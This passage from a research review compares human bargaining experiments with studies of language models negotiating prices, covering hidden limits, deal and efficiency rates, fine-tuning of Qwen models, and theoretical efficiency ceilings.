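Valley and colleagues trace the gains to "dyadic" strategies, in which a pair uses the conversation to settle on one price that suits both. In the linear equilibrium, a seller with a limit of 48 asks 57 and a buyer with a limit of 70 bids 55, so they miss a sale. If they first agree on 60, both can write down 60. Neither then has a reason to cheat, because a buyer who expects the seller to ask 60 would lose the deal by bidding 59. They may be tempted to lie during the conversation, when the buyer, for example, could claim that 52 is the most they can pay.

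Some pairs go further and tell each other their limits. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, by McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, compares face-to-face, written and no communication before the same kind of sealed bids. It attributes the benefits of talk to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one person reveals something and the other responds in kind.

Possajennikov and Saran found both strategies when they let people talk in person for three minutes. Efficiency rose from about 73% without talk to 88.4%. A few percentage points of that increase came from random draws that happened to produce more large gaps, and each point of profit was also worth five times as much money as in the sessions without talk. Pairs still missed 21% of the deals with a gap of 20 when both limits were high, and 38% when both were low, mainly because some people misstated their limits and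 held out too long.

Typed conversation has helped less than face-to-face talk. In Sopher and Sopher's experiment, computer chat raised efficiency from 73% to 81% when it took place before people learned their limits, but efficiency was 70% when it took place afterwards. People who don't yet know their limits can agree on a general policy, such as asking a fixed amount above cost, whereas people who know them have something to hide and can use the chat to bluff. Each version had only one session, so the difference between 70% and 73% could easily be chance, but there is no sign that chatting after learning the limits brings the large benefit seen in face-to-face talk.

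A formal sharing agreement worked better. Sopher and Sopher let each pair opt in to a procedure that revealed both limits after the trade and divided the profit equally. Efficiency was between 82% and 90%, even though people opted in only about half the time. The experimenters knew the true limits and could enforce the split, so lying about them gained nothing. Two firms, or their software agents, would need another way to verify each other's limits.

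Honesty explains part of the benefit of talk, but making people expect honesty doesn't necessarily help. In some of Possajennikov and Saran's sessions, each participant had a 25% chance of facing a program that always named its true limit. This didn't noticeably change how much people bluffed, although in theory it should tempt them to bluff more, since an honest opponent is easy to exploit. Asking people to "report" their limit instead of naming a price made some of them more honest but didn't change efficiency.

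### One informed party and a ten-second deadline

In some negotiations only one side knows how much there is to share, as when a union bargains with a firm whose profits it can't observe. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2018) studied this situation with 110 participants at two Californian universities. In each round, a computer chose a "pie" of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 dollars with equal probability and showed it to only one player in each pair. The pair then bargained over how much the uninformed player would get, and the informed player kept the rest.

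Both players had two seconds to choose an opening position and ten seconds to move it with mouse clicks. They could move as often as they liked but could not communicate in words. If their positions met and stayed together for 1.5 seconds, they had a deal. If time ran out first, both got nothing. Each person played 120 rounds with changing partners.

Every round of this game could end in a deal, with no money lost, if the informed player paid the uninformed player 80 cents whatever the size of the pie. But the uninformed player would then get less than a quarter of the average pie, and people tend to see an equal split as the natural outcome.

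Equal splits can't always succeed, because the uninformed player can't check a claim that the pie is small. An informed player with 6 dollars who acts as if there were only 5 pays 2.50 instead of 3 and keeps 3.50. This bluff stops being profitable only if bargaining over 5 dollars fails at least one time in seven, since 3.50 × 6/7 = 3. Repeating the calculation for smaller pies gives the last column below. The middle column of predictions comes from an equilibrium that puts efficiency ahead of equality. In this equilibrium, the players always agree when the pie is 4 dollars or more, and the uninformed player gets 2 dollars.

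| Pie (dollars) | Observed deal rate | Predicted, efficiency first | Predicted, equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 40% | 29% |
| 2 | 48% | 60% | 43% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 57% |
| 4 | 69% | 100% | 71% |
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 86% |
| 6 | 81% | 100% | 100% |

Deal rates rose with the size of the pie, as they must in any equilibrium, but people failed to agree far too often when the pie was large. Overall, they agreed in 61% of rounds and captured 68% of the money (calculated from the table). Even the equal-split equilibrium would have produced deals in 64% of rounds and captured 76% of the money. The more efficient equilibrium would have produced deals in 80% of rounds and captured 90%.

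Conflicting ideas of a reasonable deal may explain some of the shortfall. With pies of 5 or 6 dollars, 31% of the agreements gave the uninformed player 2 dollars and another 19% split the pie equally. Camerer and colleagues point to older experiments by Alvin Roth and others in which 10% to 20% of negotiations failed, although theory predicted no disagreements. Many failed because each side favoured whichever standard of fairness suited it better.

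The ten-second limit probably contributed to the failures too. More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds, and a pair still apart after 8.5 seconds had no time left to complete one. Waiting until the end is common in bargaining experiments with a known deadline, but few real negotiations last only ten seconds. The 39% figure should therefore not be taken as the normal rate at which people fail to agree when one side has private information.

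### Larger markets and several issues

People complete many more profitable transactions when they can revise their offers. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, put people in groups of six with ten possible transactions, some of which involved more than two parties. Nobody saw anyone else's valuations or bids. A transaction went through if the buyers' offers exceeded the seller's request, and a computerised auctioneer kept the difference. When everyone submitted one final bid, 27% of the profitable transactions took place, compared with more than 60% under three procedures that let people revise their bids.

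Most people raised their bids one unit at a time until the transaction went through. Comola and Fafchamps attribute many of the remaining failures to hard bargaining by buyers, who held out for an implicit profit margin of 70%, compared with 33% for sellers. They suggest that people have more practice as buyers in everyday life. A minority departed from the usual gradual approach, apparently to get a larger share, which delayed or prevented some deals.

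The remaining failure rate of nearly 40% slightly overstates the loss. The auctioneer took at least one unit from every completed transaction, so the players gained nothing from a deal with a surplus of one unit. Given how the experimenters drew the valuations, about a tenth of the profitable two-party transactions had a surplus that small.

When a negotiation covers several issues, people also have to work out which ones belong in the deal. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2021), buyers and sellers negotiated over three items, each with an even chance of being worth trading, and could make offers at any time. In some sessions they could price items only one by one, while in others they could also offer a single price for a bundle. The experiment also varied whether participants knew only their own valuations, their own valuations and the total surplus, or both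 sides' valuations.

If items can be sold in bundles, a buyer who knows the total surplus can find out which items to trade without knowing the seller's costs. Suppose that each of three items is worth 50 dollars to the buyer and that the seller's costs are 40, 90 and 40. Trading the first and third items creates a surplus of 20 dollars, but the buyer doesn't know which items those are. The buyer can subtract 20 from their own valuation of each bundle, offering 30 for any one item, 80 for any two and 130 for all three. The seller loses money on every offer except 80 for the first and third items, which exactly covers their cost. By choosing that bundle, the seller reveals which items to trade. A slightly higher offer would also give the seller a profit.

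The experiment supports this part of the theory. When people could offer bundles, those who knew only the total surplus agreed nearly as often as those who knew every valuation, and significantly more often than those who knew neither. Without bundles, knowing the total surplus didn't have this effect.

Yet better information didn't raise overall efficiency. It helped people reach agreement when the surplus was small, but they took more risks and clashed over what was fair when it was large. Bochet and colleagues say the resulting losses were similar in size to those in a study of used-car sales, which fell 12% to 23% short of full efficiency. Much of the loss in multi-issue bargaining would therefore remain even if neither side had private information. Pairs who took turns making offers were more likely to reach an efficient deal, and concessions often met the other side's latest demand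 halfway.

### Deals that should not have happened

People who know their own limits rarely agree to a deal when there are no gains from trade. Possajennikov and Saran's participants did so in 1.5% of such cases in one version and 0.8% in the other, and never after talking face to face.

False agreements are much more common when people aren't sure what the object is worth. In *No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007), 86 students could trade an asset that was worth the same to both sides. Each student privately saw a number between 0 and 100, and the asset's value was the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers, depending on the session. Any profit for one side was a loss for the other, so two fully rational people should never trade, but the students traded in 17% to 32% of cases.

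The mistake is easy to make. Suppose the value is the average of the two numbers and the seller's number is 50. The seller estimates the value at 50 and offers to sell for 60, expecting to make 10. A buyer who reasons the same way will accept only if their own number is above 70. Those buyers' numbers average 85, so the asset is worth 67.50 on average when it sells, and the seller loses an average of 7.50. Sellers lost money on their trades in five of the six versions, and people learned little over 20 rounds.

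These trades lost no value because the asset was worth the same to both sides. The relevant human benchmark for a model given its exact limit is Possajennikov and Saran's false agreement rate of around 1%.

### Human baselines

The table lists results for missed deals and lost value. The last column gives the largest share of the gains that any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure allows. Dashes mark unavailable figures.

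| Study | Procedure | Issues | Private information | Good deals missed | Gains captured | Most that theory allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sopher and Sopher | One sealed price each | 1 | Both limits | – | 73% | 84% |
| Sopher and Sopher | Typed chat after learning limits, then sealed prices | 1 | Both limits | – | 70% | 84% |
| Parco and Murphy | One sealed price each | 1 | Both limits | About 30% | 86% | 92% |
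| Possajennikov and Saran (first version) | One sealed price each | 1 | Both limits | 39% | 73% | 100% |
| Possajennikov and Saran (first version) | Face-to-face talk, then sealed prices | 1 | Both limits | 22% | 88% | 100% |
| Camerer and colleagues | Ten seconds of open offers | 1 | Size of the pie, one side | 39% | 68% | 100% |
| Comola and Fafchamps | Six-player market, one final bid | 1 per deal | All valuations | 73% | – | – |
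| Comola and Fafchamps | Six-player market, bids open to revision | 1 per deal | All valuations | Under 40% | – | – |
| Bochet and colleagues | Open offers | 3 | Varied | – | Roughly 77–88% | Up to 100% |

None of these procedures matches the usual test for language models, in which two agents exchange messages and several rounds of binding offers. The sealed-price results are a fair comparison only for models that also submit a single price at the same time as the other side. A model with ten rounds can see that an offer was 2 dollars short and improve it, so a failure rate below the 30% or 39% found with sealed bids would be little evidence that it bargains better than people.

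The two procedures that allowed conversation are closer to language-model negotiation. Typed chat after each person learned their own limit is the closest match in how the parties communicate, but that result comes from one session of 20 people. The face-to-face result is a harder benchmark to match, although people there had only two possible limits each and could see who they were dealing with.

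Camerer and colleagues' figures shouldn't be compared with those of models that bargain without a time limit. The six-player markets are useful mainly for showing how much revision helps, because their hidden bids and an auctioneer that keeps the difference are unusual. The three-issue results are a reasonable guide for models that bargain over several items, if the models, like the human subjects, can offer bundles.

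Practice makes little difference to these comparisons. Efficiency barely changed over Possajennikov and Saran's 40 rounds, and deal rates in Camerer and colleagues' experiment were only about 3 percentage points higher in the second half of 120 rounds. Gains captured are safer to compare across experiments than deal rates, because they depend less on how many small-surplus pairs each experiment included.

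## Language models haggling over a price with both limits hidden

In two experiments that come close to ordinary haggling, two models bargain over a single price, each knowing only its own limit, and can make several offers. Both also include cases where no deal is worth making, so they measure agreements that shouldn't have been made as well as missed deals.

### An early test with one model

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over an unnamed item. The seller's and buyer's limits each had ten possible values, from $1,000 to $1,900 in steps of $100. They ran every combination ten times, for 1,000 conversations in all. The copies could only name a price, accept, reject or end the conversation, so neither could try to persuade the other.

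When the buyer's limit was above the seller's, the copies agreed 91.8% of the time and captured 92.7% of the possible gains. The prompt seems to have caused some of the failures. It told each copy to be "aggressive" and to keep negotiating even after receiving an acceptable offer, if it believed it could do better. In one conversation, the seller's limit was 1,000 and the buyer's was 1,100. The buyer offered 1,050, the seller countered with 1,200, and the buyer walked away.

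When there was nothing to gain from a deal, the copies still agreed about 5% of the time. Most of these false agreements were near misses. A buyer with a limit of 1,800 and a seller with a limit of 1,900 did worst, agreeing in four of their ten conversations. Another buyer, with a limit of 1,100, accepted 1,200 because it was "close". This happened even though Deng and colleagues had repeatedly stated in the prompt that the limit was absolute, which they added because agents in earlier versions sometimes treated their limit as a target.

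Prices were near the midpoint between the two limits, off by about 8.7% of the gap on average. In a separate set of conversations, the researchers told both copies to hurry and varied who knew what. When both knew both limits and the gap was large, the seller, who made the first offer, kept about 78% of the gains. When only the buyer knew both limits, the split was roughly even, so hiding its limit from the seller raised the buyer's share by over a quarter of the surplus.

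### Fifteen thousand negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues ran a much larger test with five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, 400 with gains from trade and 200 without.

The items came from the classified-ads site Craigslist and from Amazon price histories. Both agents could look up a high and a low market price. For a Craigslist item, the high price was the posted price and the low price was half of it. The seller's limit was a random figure between 60% and 90% of the low price, and the buyer's was between 40% of the low price and slightly more than the high price. For a bicycle posted at 200 dollars, the seller's limit would be between 60 and 90 dollars and the buyer's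 between 40 and 210.

The models closed 93.9% of the deals that could benefit both sides. The table gives the percentage for each pairing.

| Buyer | o3 selling | GPT-4.1 selling | Gemini Flash selling | DeepSeek selling | Gemini Pro selling | All sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 98.8 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek | 91.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 94.4 |
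| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.5 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| All buyers | 95.6 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 93.9 |

As a buyer, Gemini Flash took part in a fifth of the negotiations but accounted for about 44% of the missed deals. Sellers differed much less from one another. The difference between o3 and GPT-4.1 as sellers was 8 deals in 2,000, which could easily be chance.

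A model's deal rate also depends on its opponent. DeepSeek reached a deal in 98.8% of negotiations when buying from GPT-4.1 and 87.5% when buying from Gemini Pro. Testing a model against only one opponent could therefore overstate or understate how often it reaches a deal with others.

### Cheap and expensive items

Bergemann and colleagues also sorted the results into five equal groups by the buyer's limit in dollars. As a buyer, o3 closed 97% to 99% of deals in every group. Gemini Flash closed 87.5% in the group with the lowest limits, 79.8% in the next and 89.5% in the group with the highest. Gemini Flash's share of the surplus rose more steadily, from 17% to 30%, while o3's stayed between 44% and 50%. When they grouped the results by the seller's limit instead, no seller's deal rate varied by more than 5 percentage points.

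The researchers conclude that weak bargainers do better on expensive items because a wide gap between the buyer's and seller's limits makes up for poor tactics. That is plausible for surplus shares, but the groups don't isolate the size of that gap. A buyer's limit of 300 dollars could be generous for a cheap item or tight for an expensive one. Gemini Flash's drop in the second group also comes from the same 80 listings repeated with five sellers, so a few awkward listings may explain much of it. Grouping the results by the gap would be more informative, because theory predicts that deals with the smallest gaps fail first.

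### False agreements and the o3 buyer

When there were no gains from trade, the models nearly always walked away. Sellers accepted a price below their limit in 55 of 5,000 negotiations, and buyers accepted one above theirs in 8. The false agreement rate was therefore between 1.1% and 1.3%, close to the roughly 1% that Possajennikov and Saran found among people.

Almost all of the sellers' mistakes came against one buyer. The table counts them, using the published percentages.

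| Seller | False agreements with the o3 buyer (out of 200) | With the other four buyers (out of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 where no price could satisfy both limits, but it never did so with any other buyer. Without o3 as a buyer, the sellers' measured error rate would have been about 0.1%, and GPT-4.1 would have appeared never to make this mistake.

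Bergemann and colleagues attribute the errors to pressure from a stronger opponent. Tough opening bids can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini Pro's were slightly more aggressive than o3's and no seller accepted a price below its limit from Gemini Pro. Some sellers may have accepted such a price because the buyer offered something else as well. The command for making an offer has an optional field for extras, and the prompt encourages agents to explore bonuses and bundles, but only the price counts toward the payoff. The published figures don't show whether side offers led to any of the errors.

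False agreements were rarer when a good deal was available. In about 40 of those 10,000 negotiations, one side agreed to a price outside the zone. The prompt probably helped keep all these figures low because it instructed agents to recall their limit and calculate their gain before each decision. A model with a shorter prompt might do worse.

### Why the firmest buyer closed the most deals

o3 kept the largest share and had the highest deal rate in both roles, even though tough bargaining might be expected to cause more failed negotiations. The table shows how each model bargained when there were gains from trade. "Conceded per round" is the fraction of its remaining possible gain that a model gave up each time it improved its offer.

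| Model | Share kept as buyer | Share kept as seller | Conceded per round as buyer | Conceded per round as seller | Seller's opening price, as a multiple of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 47% | 55% | 3.04 |
| Gemini Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 51% | 43% | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek | 35.1% | 49.6% | 52% | 50% | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 53% | 52% | 2.07 |
| Gemini Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 67% | 54% | 2.14 |

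Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success as a seller to opening very high and then conceding quickly. Suppose its limit is 100 dollars. If it opens at 304 and gives up 55% of the gap between its price and its limit each time, its next prices are 192, 141 and 119. GPT-4.1, with the same limit, opening at 207 and conceding 52%, would go to 151, 125 and 112. After three concessions the two are only 7 dollars apart, so o3 can still sell to nearly the same buyers, and it has also had a chance to sell at 192. In this tournament a deal in round eight is worth as much as a deal in round two, so a very high opening doesn't hurt the seller as long as it comes down in time.

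Bergemann and colleagues' explanation for Gemini Flash is less convincing. They argue that a buyer that concedes quickly reveals how much it will pay, so the seller can hold out for more. That would explain Gemini Flash's small share of the surplus but not its missed deals, because a buyer that raises its bids quickly should reach an acceptable price sooner. Although it conceded quickly, it seems to have missed deals by giving up. Its negotiations as a buyer were the shortest, averaging 5.7 rounds out of a possible ten, and the researchers associate its style with more walk-aways. Tough sellers weren't the main problem, since it closed only 83.3% of deals even with DeepSeek, the seller that kept the smallest share.

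It is unclear whether firmness itself leads to more deals. Among buyers, the models that conceded faster closed fewer deals (a correlation of −0.99), but among sellers they closed more (+0.87). Gemini Pro, the seller that conceded most slowly, had the lowest deal rate. With only five models, neither correlation is strong evidence.

The concession rate is also a poor measure of firmness because it excludes negotiations that ended without a valid deal. The rate depends partly on the final price, too. If a buyer with a limit of 100 opens at 60 and then settles in one step, it concedes 25% of its remaining gain at a price of 70 and 87.5% at a price of 95. Any buyer that sellers push close to its limit will therefore appear to concede quickly.

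General ability could explain both of o3's results. A model that is better at keeping track of offers and judging when the other side is near its limit would get better prices and lose fewer deals. An experimenter could separate ability from firmness by keeping the model fixed and changing only its opening price or the pace of its concessions, but the tournament didn't do this.

### Training the same model to hold out

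A second experiment in the same paper comes closer, because it changes how a given model bargains. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, each in two stages. The models have 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

In the first stage, the models learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates many times and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The opponent was always GPT-4.1. The researchers tested every version as buyer and seller against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not met in training. These are the results against GPT-4.1 when there were gains from trade:

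| Model and role | Deal rate: original → imitation → reinforcement | Surplus share: original → imitation → reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% |

Imitation raised the surplus share in all four cases and lowered the deal rate in three. The 14B seller went from missing 3% of the good deals to missing half of them, and against o3-mini it missed 59%. These results show the familiar trade-off between a better price and a better chance of a deal, which counts against reading the tournament as proof that firmness closes deals. Imitation may have taught the models to hold out without teaching them when to stop. However, the results don't isolate the effect of firmness, because imitation changes much more than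 that.

The 8B buyer was the exception. It was a weak negotiator to begin with, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest that imitation mainly taught it to bargain coherently. (Their text gives its original deal rate as 53.5%, but the improvement they report, 16.3 points, matches the 70% in their results table.)

Holding out didn't always benefit even the model doing it. Multiplying the deal rate by the surplus share gives a rough measure of how much of the available surplus a model captures. Imitation raised this measure from 23% to 32% for the 14B buyer but lowered it from 38% to 29% for the 14B seller, whose lost deals outweighed its better prices. The pair's combined gains fell in both cases.

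Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of this. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Besides points for valid commands and consistent offers, a model received its share of the surplus for a profitable deal and zero for either a loss-making deal or walking away. When there were no gains from trade, a model therefore had no more reason to refuse a bad deal than to accept it.

The 8B seller's false agreements fit this explanation. When no good deal existed, it sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25%, so a larger or better-prepared model may avoid these sales even without the missing penalty.

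The reward explains the fall in surplus shares less well. Its surplus part should favour whatever raises the deal rate multiplied by the share. For the 14B model, reinforcement learning raised this product in the seller's role about as much as it lowered it in the buyer's. For the 8B model, training lowered the product in both roles, from 35% to 14% as a buyer and from 43% to 25% as a seller, although the reward was meant to raise it.

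Part of the reason may be how the training method compares attempts. It runs the same negotiation eight times, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's, and divides by the group's spread. Suppose seven attempts end without a deal, one succeeds, and the other parts of the reward are equal. The successful attempt then gets the same boost whether the model kept 10% of the surplus or 90%. In difficult negotiations, this would teach a model to close at any profitable price. Bergemann and colleagues don't test this possibility. They propose an explicit penalty for loss-making deals, a wider range of opponents, and training a model to respect its limit before training it to seek a better price.

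### How many deals theory allows

The tournament's 93.9% deal rate is hard to judge without knowing how many deals self-interested bargainers could have closed at best. Bergemann and colleagues don't calculate this second best, so the figures below come from a separate calculation that applies Myerson and Satterthwaite's condition to the sampling rule for Craigslist items.

Prices are in units of the item's low market price. The seller's limit *s* is uniform between 0.6 and 0.9, and the buyer's limit *b* is uniform between 0.4 and 2.1. The virtual valuations are 2*b* − 2.1 for the buyer and 2*s* − 0.6 for the seller, so the buyer's minus the seller's is 2(*b* − *s*) − 1.5. The condition requires this difference to average at least zero among the pairs that trade, so *b* − *s* must average at least 0.75. If every worthwhile trade went through, *b* − *s* would average only 0.678.

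Suppose, as before, that the parties trade only when the gap is at least *k*. The largest gap a given seller can meet is 2.1 − *s*, which is uniform between 1.2 and 1.5. Its mean is 1.35 and the mean of its square is 1.83. The number of trades is then proportional to 1.35 − *k*, and their total gains are proportional to (1.83 − *k*²)/2. Setting the average gap equal to 0.75 gives

*k*² − 1.5*k* + 0.195 = 0, so *k* ≈ 0.144.

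For the bicycle posted at 200 dollars, whose low price is 100, the second best drops every deal worth less than about 14.40 dollars. It closes 89.3% of the beneficial deals, (1.35 − *k*)/1.35, and keeps 98.9% of the gains, (1.83 − *k*²)/1.83.

A fixed price of 90 dollars does almost as well. Every seller of this kind of bicycle would accept it, as would every buyer with a limit of 90 dollars or more, so it would close 88.9% of the good deals and capture 98.4% of the gains without haggling. Some experiments use an easier problem. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a bargaining task in which sellers' limits lie between 1.20 and 2.10 and buyers' between 2.10 and 3.00. Every buyer and seller in that task could accept a fixed price of 2.10, so hidden limits don't make any missed deal unavoidable.

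The ceiling is lower when buyers' and sellers' limits are closer together. For example, the price of one Amazon hair dryer in the tournament's catalogue ranged from $365.49 to $429.99, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of 72% of the good deals and 92% of the gains. About 40% of the catalogue came from Amazon, but the published results don't separate those items from the rest, so the 93.9% can't be compared with a single ceiling.

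Deng and colleagues' experiment allows a more direct comparison because its limits came from a known grid. They compared their results with a theoretical figure of about 74% of the gains, which comes from an example chosen to be unfavourable. Liu and colleagues have since found examples where the second best is arbitrarily close to 50%. For the grid that Deng and colleagues used, a discrete version of the same calculation puts the second best at 91.6% of the gains and 74.7% of the good deals. Gemini 1.0 Ultra captured 92.7% of the gains, about the same as the second best, but closed 91.8% of the good deals, far more than the second best.

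Models can exceed the ceiling on deal rate and still lose more value than the second best. If the 6.1% of deals missed in the tournament had been the ones with the smallest gaps, the loss on Craigslist items would have been about 0.4% of the gains. If the misses had been unrelated to the size of the gap, the loss would have been about 6%, several times the 1.1% that is unavoidable in theory. The published deal rates don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

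If Craigslist items sold at about the overall rate, the theorem implies that some owners could have done better on average by giving their model a false limit, because false agreements were too rare for taking part to leave owners worse off on average.

Gemini Flash kept an average of 11.6% of the surplus when buying from o3, so its owner could be strongly tempted to enter a false limit. If the bicycle's seller has a limit of 75 dollars and the buyer's true limit is 150, the buyer pays about 141 and gains about 9. If the owner instead enters a limit of 120, a deal is still always possible, because 120 is above any limit the seller could have. If the model again keeps 11.6% of the surplus, now measured from the false limit, it pays about 115 and the owner gains 35. The false limit might lead to more failed negotiations, which the tournament didn't test. If owners on both sides misstated their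 limits in this way, some of the deals that the models now close would fail.

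## People and models in the same games

The deal rates in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament can't show whether models bargain better than people, because the experiments with people used different rules. A few other studies allow a closer comparison, either because models play a game that people have also played or because people bargain with a model.

### Trading coloured chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a three-player trading game for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and 1 dollar. The simplest version has green and red chips, and harder versions add blue and then purple.

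A game has nine turns. On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour in exchange for some of another. The other two accept or decline at the same time, and if both accept, the game picks one of them at random. Everyone can see how many chips the others hold, but not what those chips are worth to them.

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States through Prolific to play 144 games in groups of three. Participants earned $4 plus whatever they gained by trading, for an average of $12.24 over two games. The researchers then replayed every game, with the same starting chips and values, using separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game, estimate how likely the other players are to hold each possible set of values, propose the trade with the highest expected gain, and accept any offer that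 makes a profit.

Green chips work like money because they are worth the same to everyone, 50 cents each. Suppose a player who values red chips at 60 cents each gives 3 green chips for 2 red ones. This player pays $1.50 for chips worth $1.20 and loses 30 cents. The partner, who values red chips at 20 cents each, gives up 40 cents' worth and comes out $1.10 ahead. Their combined gain is 80 cents because each of the two red chips is worth 40 cents more to its new owner. The trade is a false agreement, yet it raises joint efficiency. At a price of 2 green chips, the buyer would gain 20 cents and the seller 60, again 80 cents in total.

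Gemini often made trades like the first one. In the two-colour game, it lost 30 cents on average when its proposals were accepted, although its prompt included an instruction never to propose a trade that lost money.

The table shows each group's total gain as a share of the Pareto bound, which is the largest total gain that reallocating the chips could produce without leaving any player worse off than at the start.

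| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

People's gains did not differ significantly from GPT-4o's in any version of the game. With three or four colours, people gained significantly more than Gemini and significantly less than the Bayesian agents, but with two colours neither difference was significant. Qian and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that had the models draft several proposals and choose one, but it made little difference.

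### Why the bound is so hard to reach

Hidden values are only one reason every group fell short. Players can also run out of green chips, so how they split the gains affects how much they can gain in total. In the sale of a single bicycle, the price doesn't affect the total gain.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, value red chips at 90, 50 and 20 cents. To reach the bound, A buys all ten of C's red chips for 4 green ones, which is what they are worth to C. A then buys six of B's red chips for the other 6 green chips, which is also what they are worth to B. The total gain is $9.40, and A gets all of it.

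If A and C split their gains almost evenly instead, A trades all 10 green chips for nine of C's red ones, and together they gain $6.30. The only worthwhile trade left moves C's last red chip to B, which adds 30 cents. The total is $6.60, or 70% of the bound, even if everyone knows everyone else's values. So the 40% or more that people left unclaimed can't all be due to secrecy or poor bargaining.

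The Bayesian agents' results aren't a realistic target either. These agents assume that others will accept any profitable offer, which is true in a group of only Bayesian agents, but a self-interested person might hold out for a better price.

### Similar totals from very different offers

GPT-4o matched people's total gains while making much less demanding offers. These are the averages for the three-colour game:

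| Proposer | Proposer's gain, accepted offers | Proposer's gain if rejected offers had gone through | Chips given per chip received, accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

People tended to swap equal numbers of chips. This looks fair but may not be, because the chips can have very different values. GPT-4o usually gave more chips than it received and kept about a third as much value per accepted offer as people did. Since the groups' totals were similar, either the players who accepted GPT-4o's offers must have gained the remaining value or GPT-4o completed more trades.

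The other players readily accepted the models' offers and often rejected the Bayesian agents' offers, yet the Bayesian agents gained the most. A rejection in this game does much less harm than an impasse, because it uses up only one of nine turns and the players can still trade later. It also helps the Bayesian agents, which can then rule out any valuations that would have led the others to accept.

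A player who accepts a trade quickly may be unable to take a better one later. In one game, Player 3 valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10, and gained $1.80 by accepting nine blue for nine red from Player 1. On the next turn, Player 2 offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained Player 3 $2.00, but Player 3 had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this "forced regret" and found a lot of it among GPT-4o agents, which committed their chips early. Forced regret does not measure inefficiency, because if we compare just these two swaps, the group loses value only if the second would have given Players 2 and 3 a larger combined gain than the first gave Players 1 and 3.

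Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, produced much less value than GPT-4o. They rarely proposed a losing trade, but about 90% of their offers were one chip for one chip. At one chip per trade, nine turns can move at most nine red chips, but the best outcome in the example above requires moving 16.

### Supply contracts with hidden and false costs

*Talking terms*, by Kirshner, Pan and Wu, compared models with people in a supply-chain negotiation. A supplier and a retailer bargain over a wholesale price and an order quantity without knowing what demand will be. The human results come from an earlier experiment by Davis and Hyndman. The models played in eight groups of three suppliers and three retailers, according to *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

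The models used simple rules of thumb and mostly bargained like people, but they were more likely to agree. This made the supply chain more efficient, though it may have made the split less equal. Disclosing the supplier's cost helped both people and models, and the models were less efficient when that cost was hidden.

Kirshner and colleagues may be too harsh in attributing the models' agreeableness to a "myopic" view that any agreement is better than none. If a negotiator gets nothing without a deal, any profitable contract is better than none, and accepting it is a mistake only if holding out would probably have brought better terms. A person who refuses a small profit because the other side is getting a large one doesn't make the split fairer in that negotiation, and both sides lose the whole surplus.

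Liang and Xu report that Davis and Hyndman's participants, the human benchmark for the models, agreed at a high rate with little delay, even when information was private. The models therefore can't have had many missed deals to recover.

Unlike the haggling tournament, the experiment also tested what happens when an owner misleads its own agent. When Kirshner and colleagues led agents to believe their costs were higher than they were, the supplier could do better while leaving retailers worse off and reducing overall efficiency.

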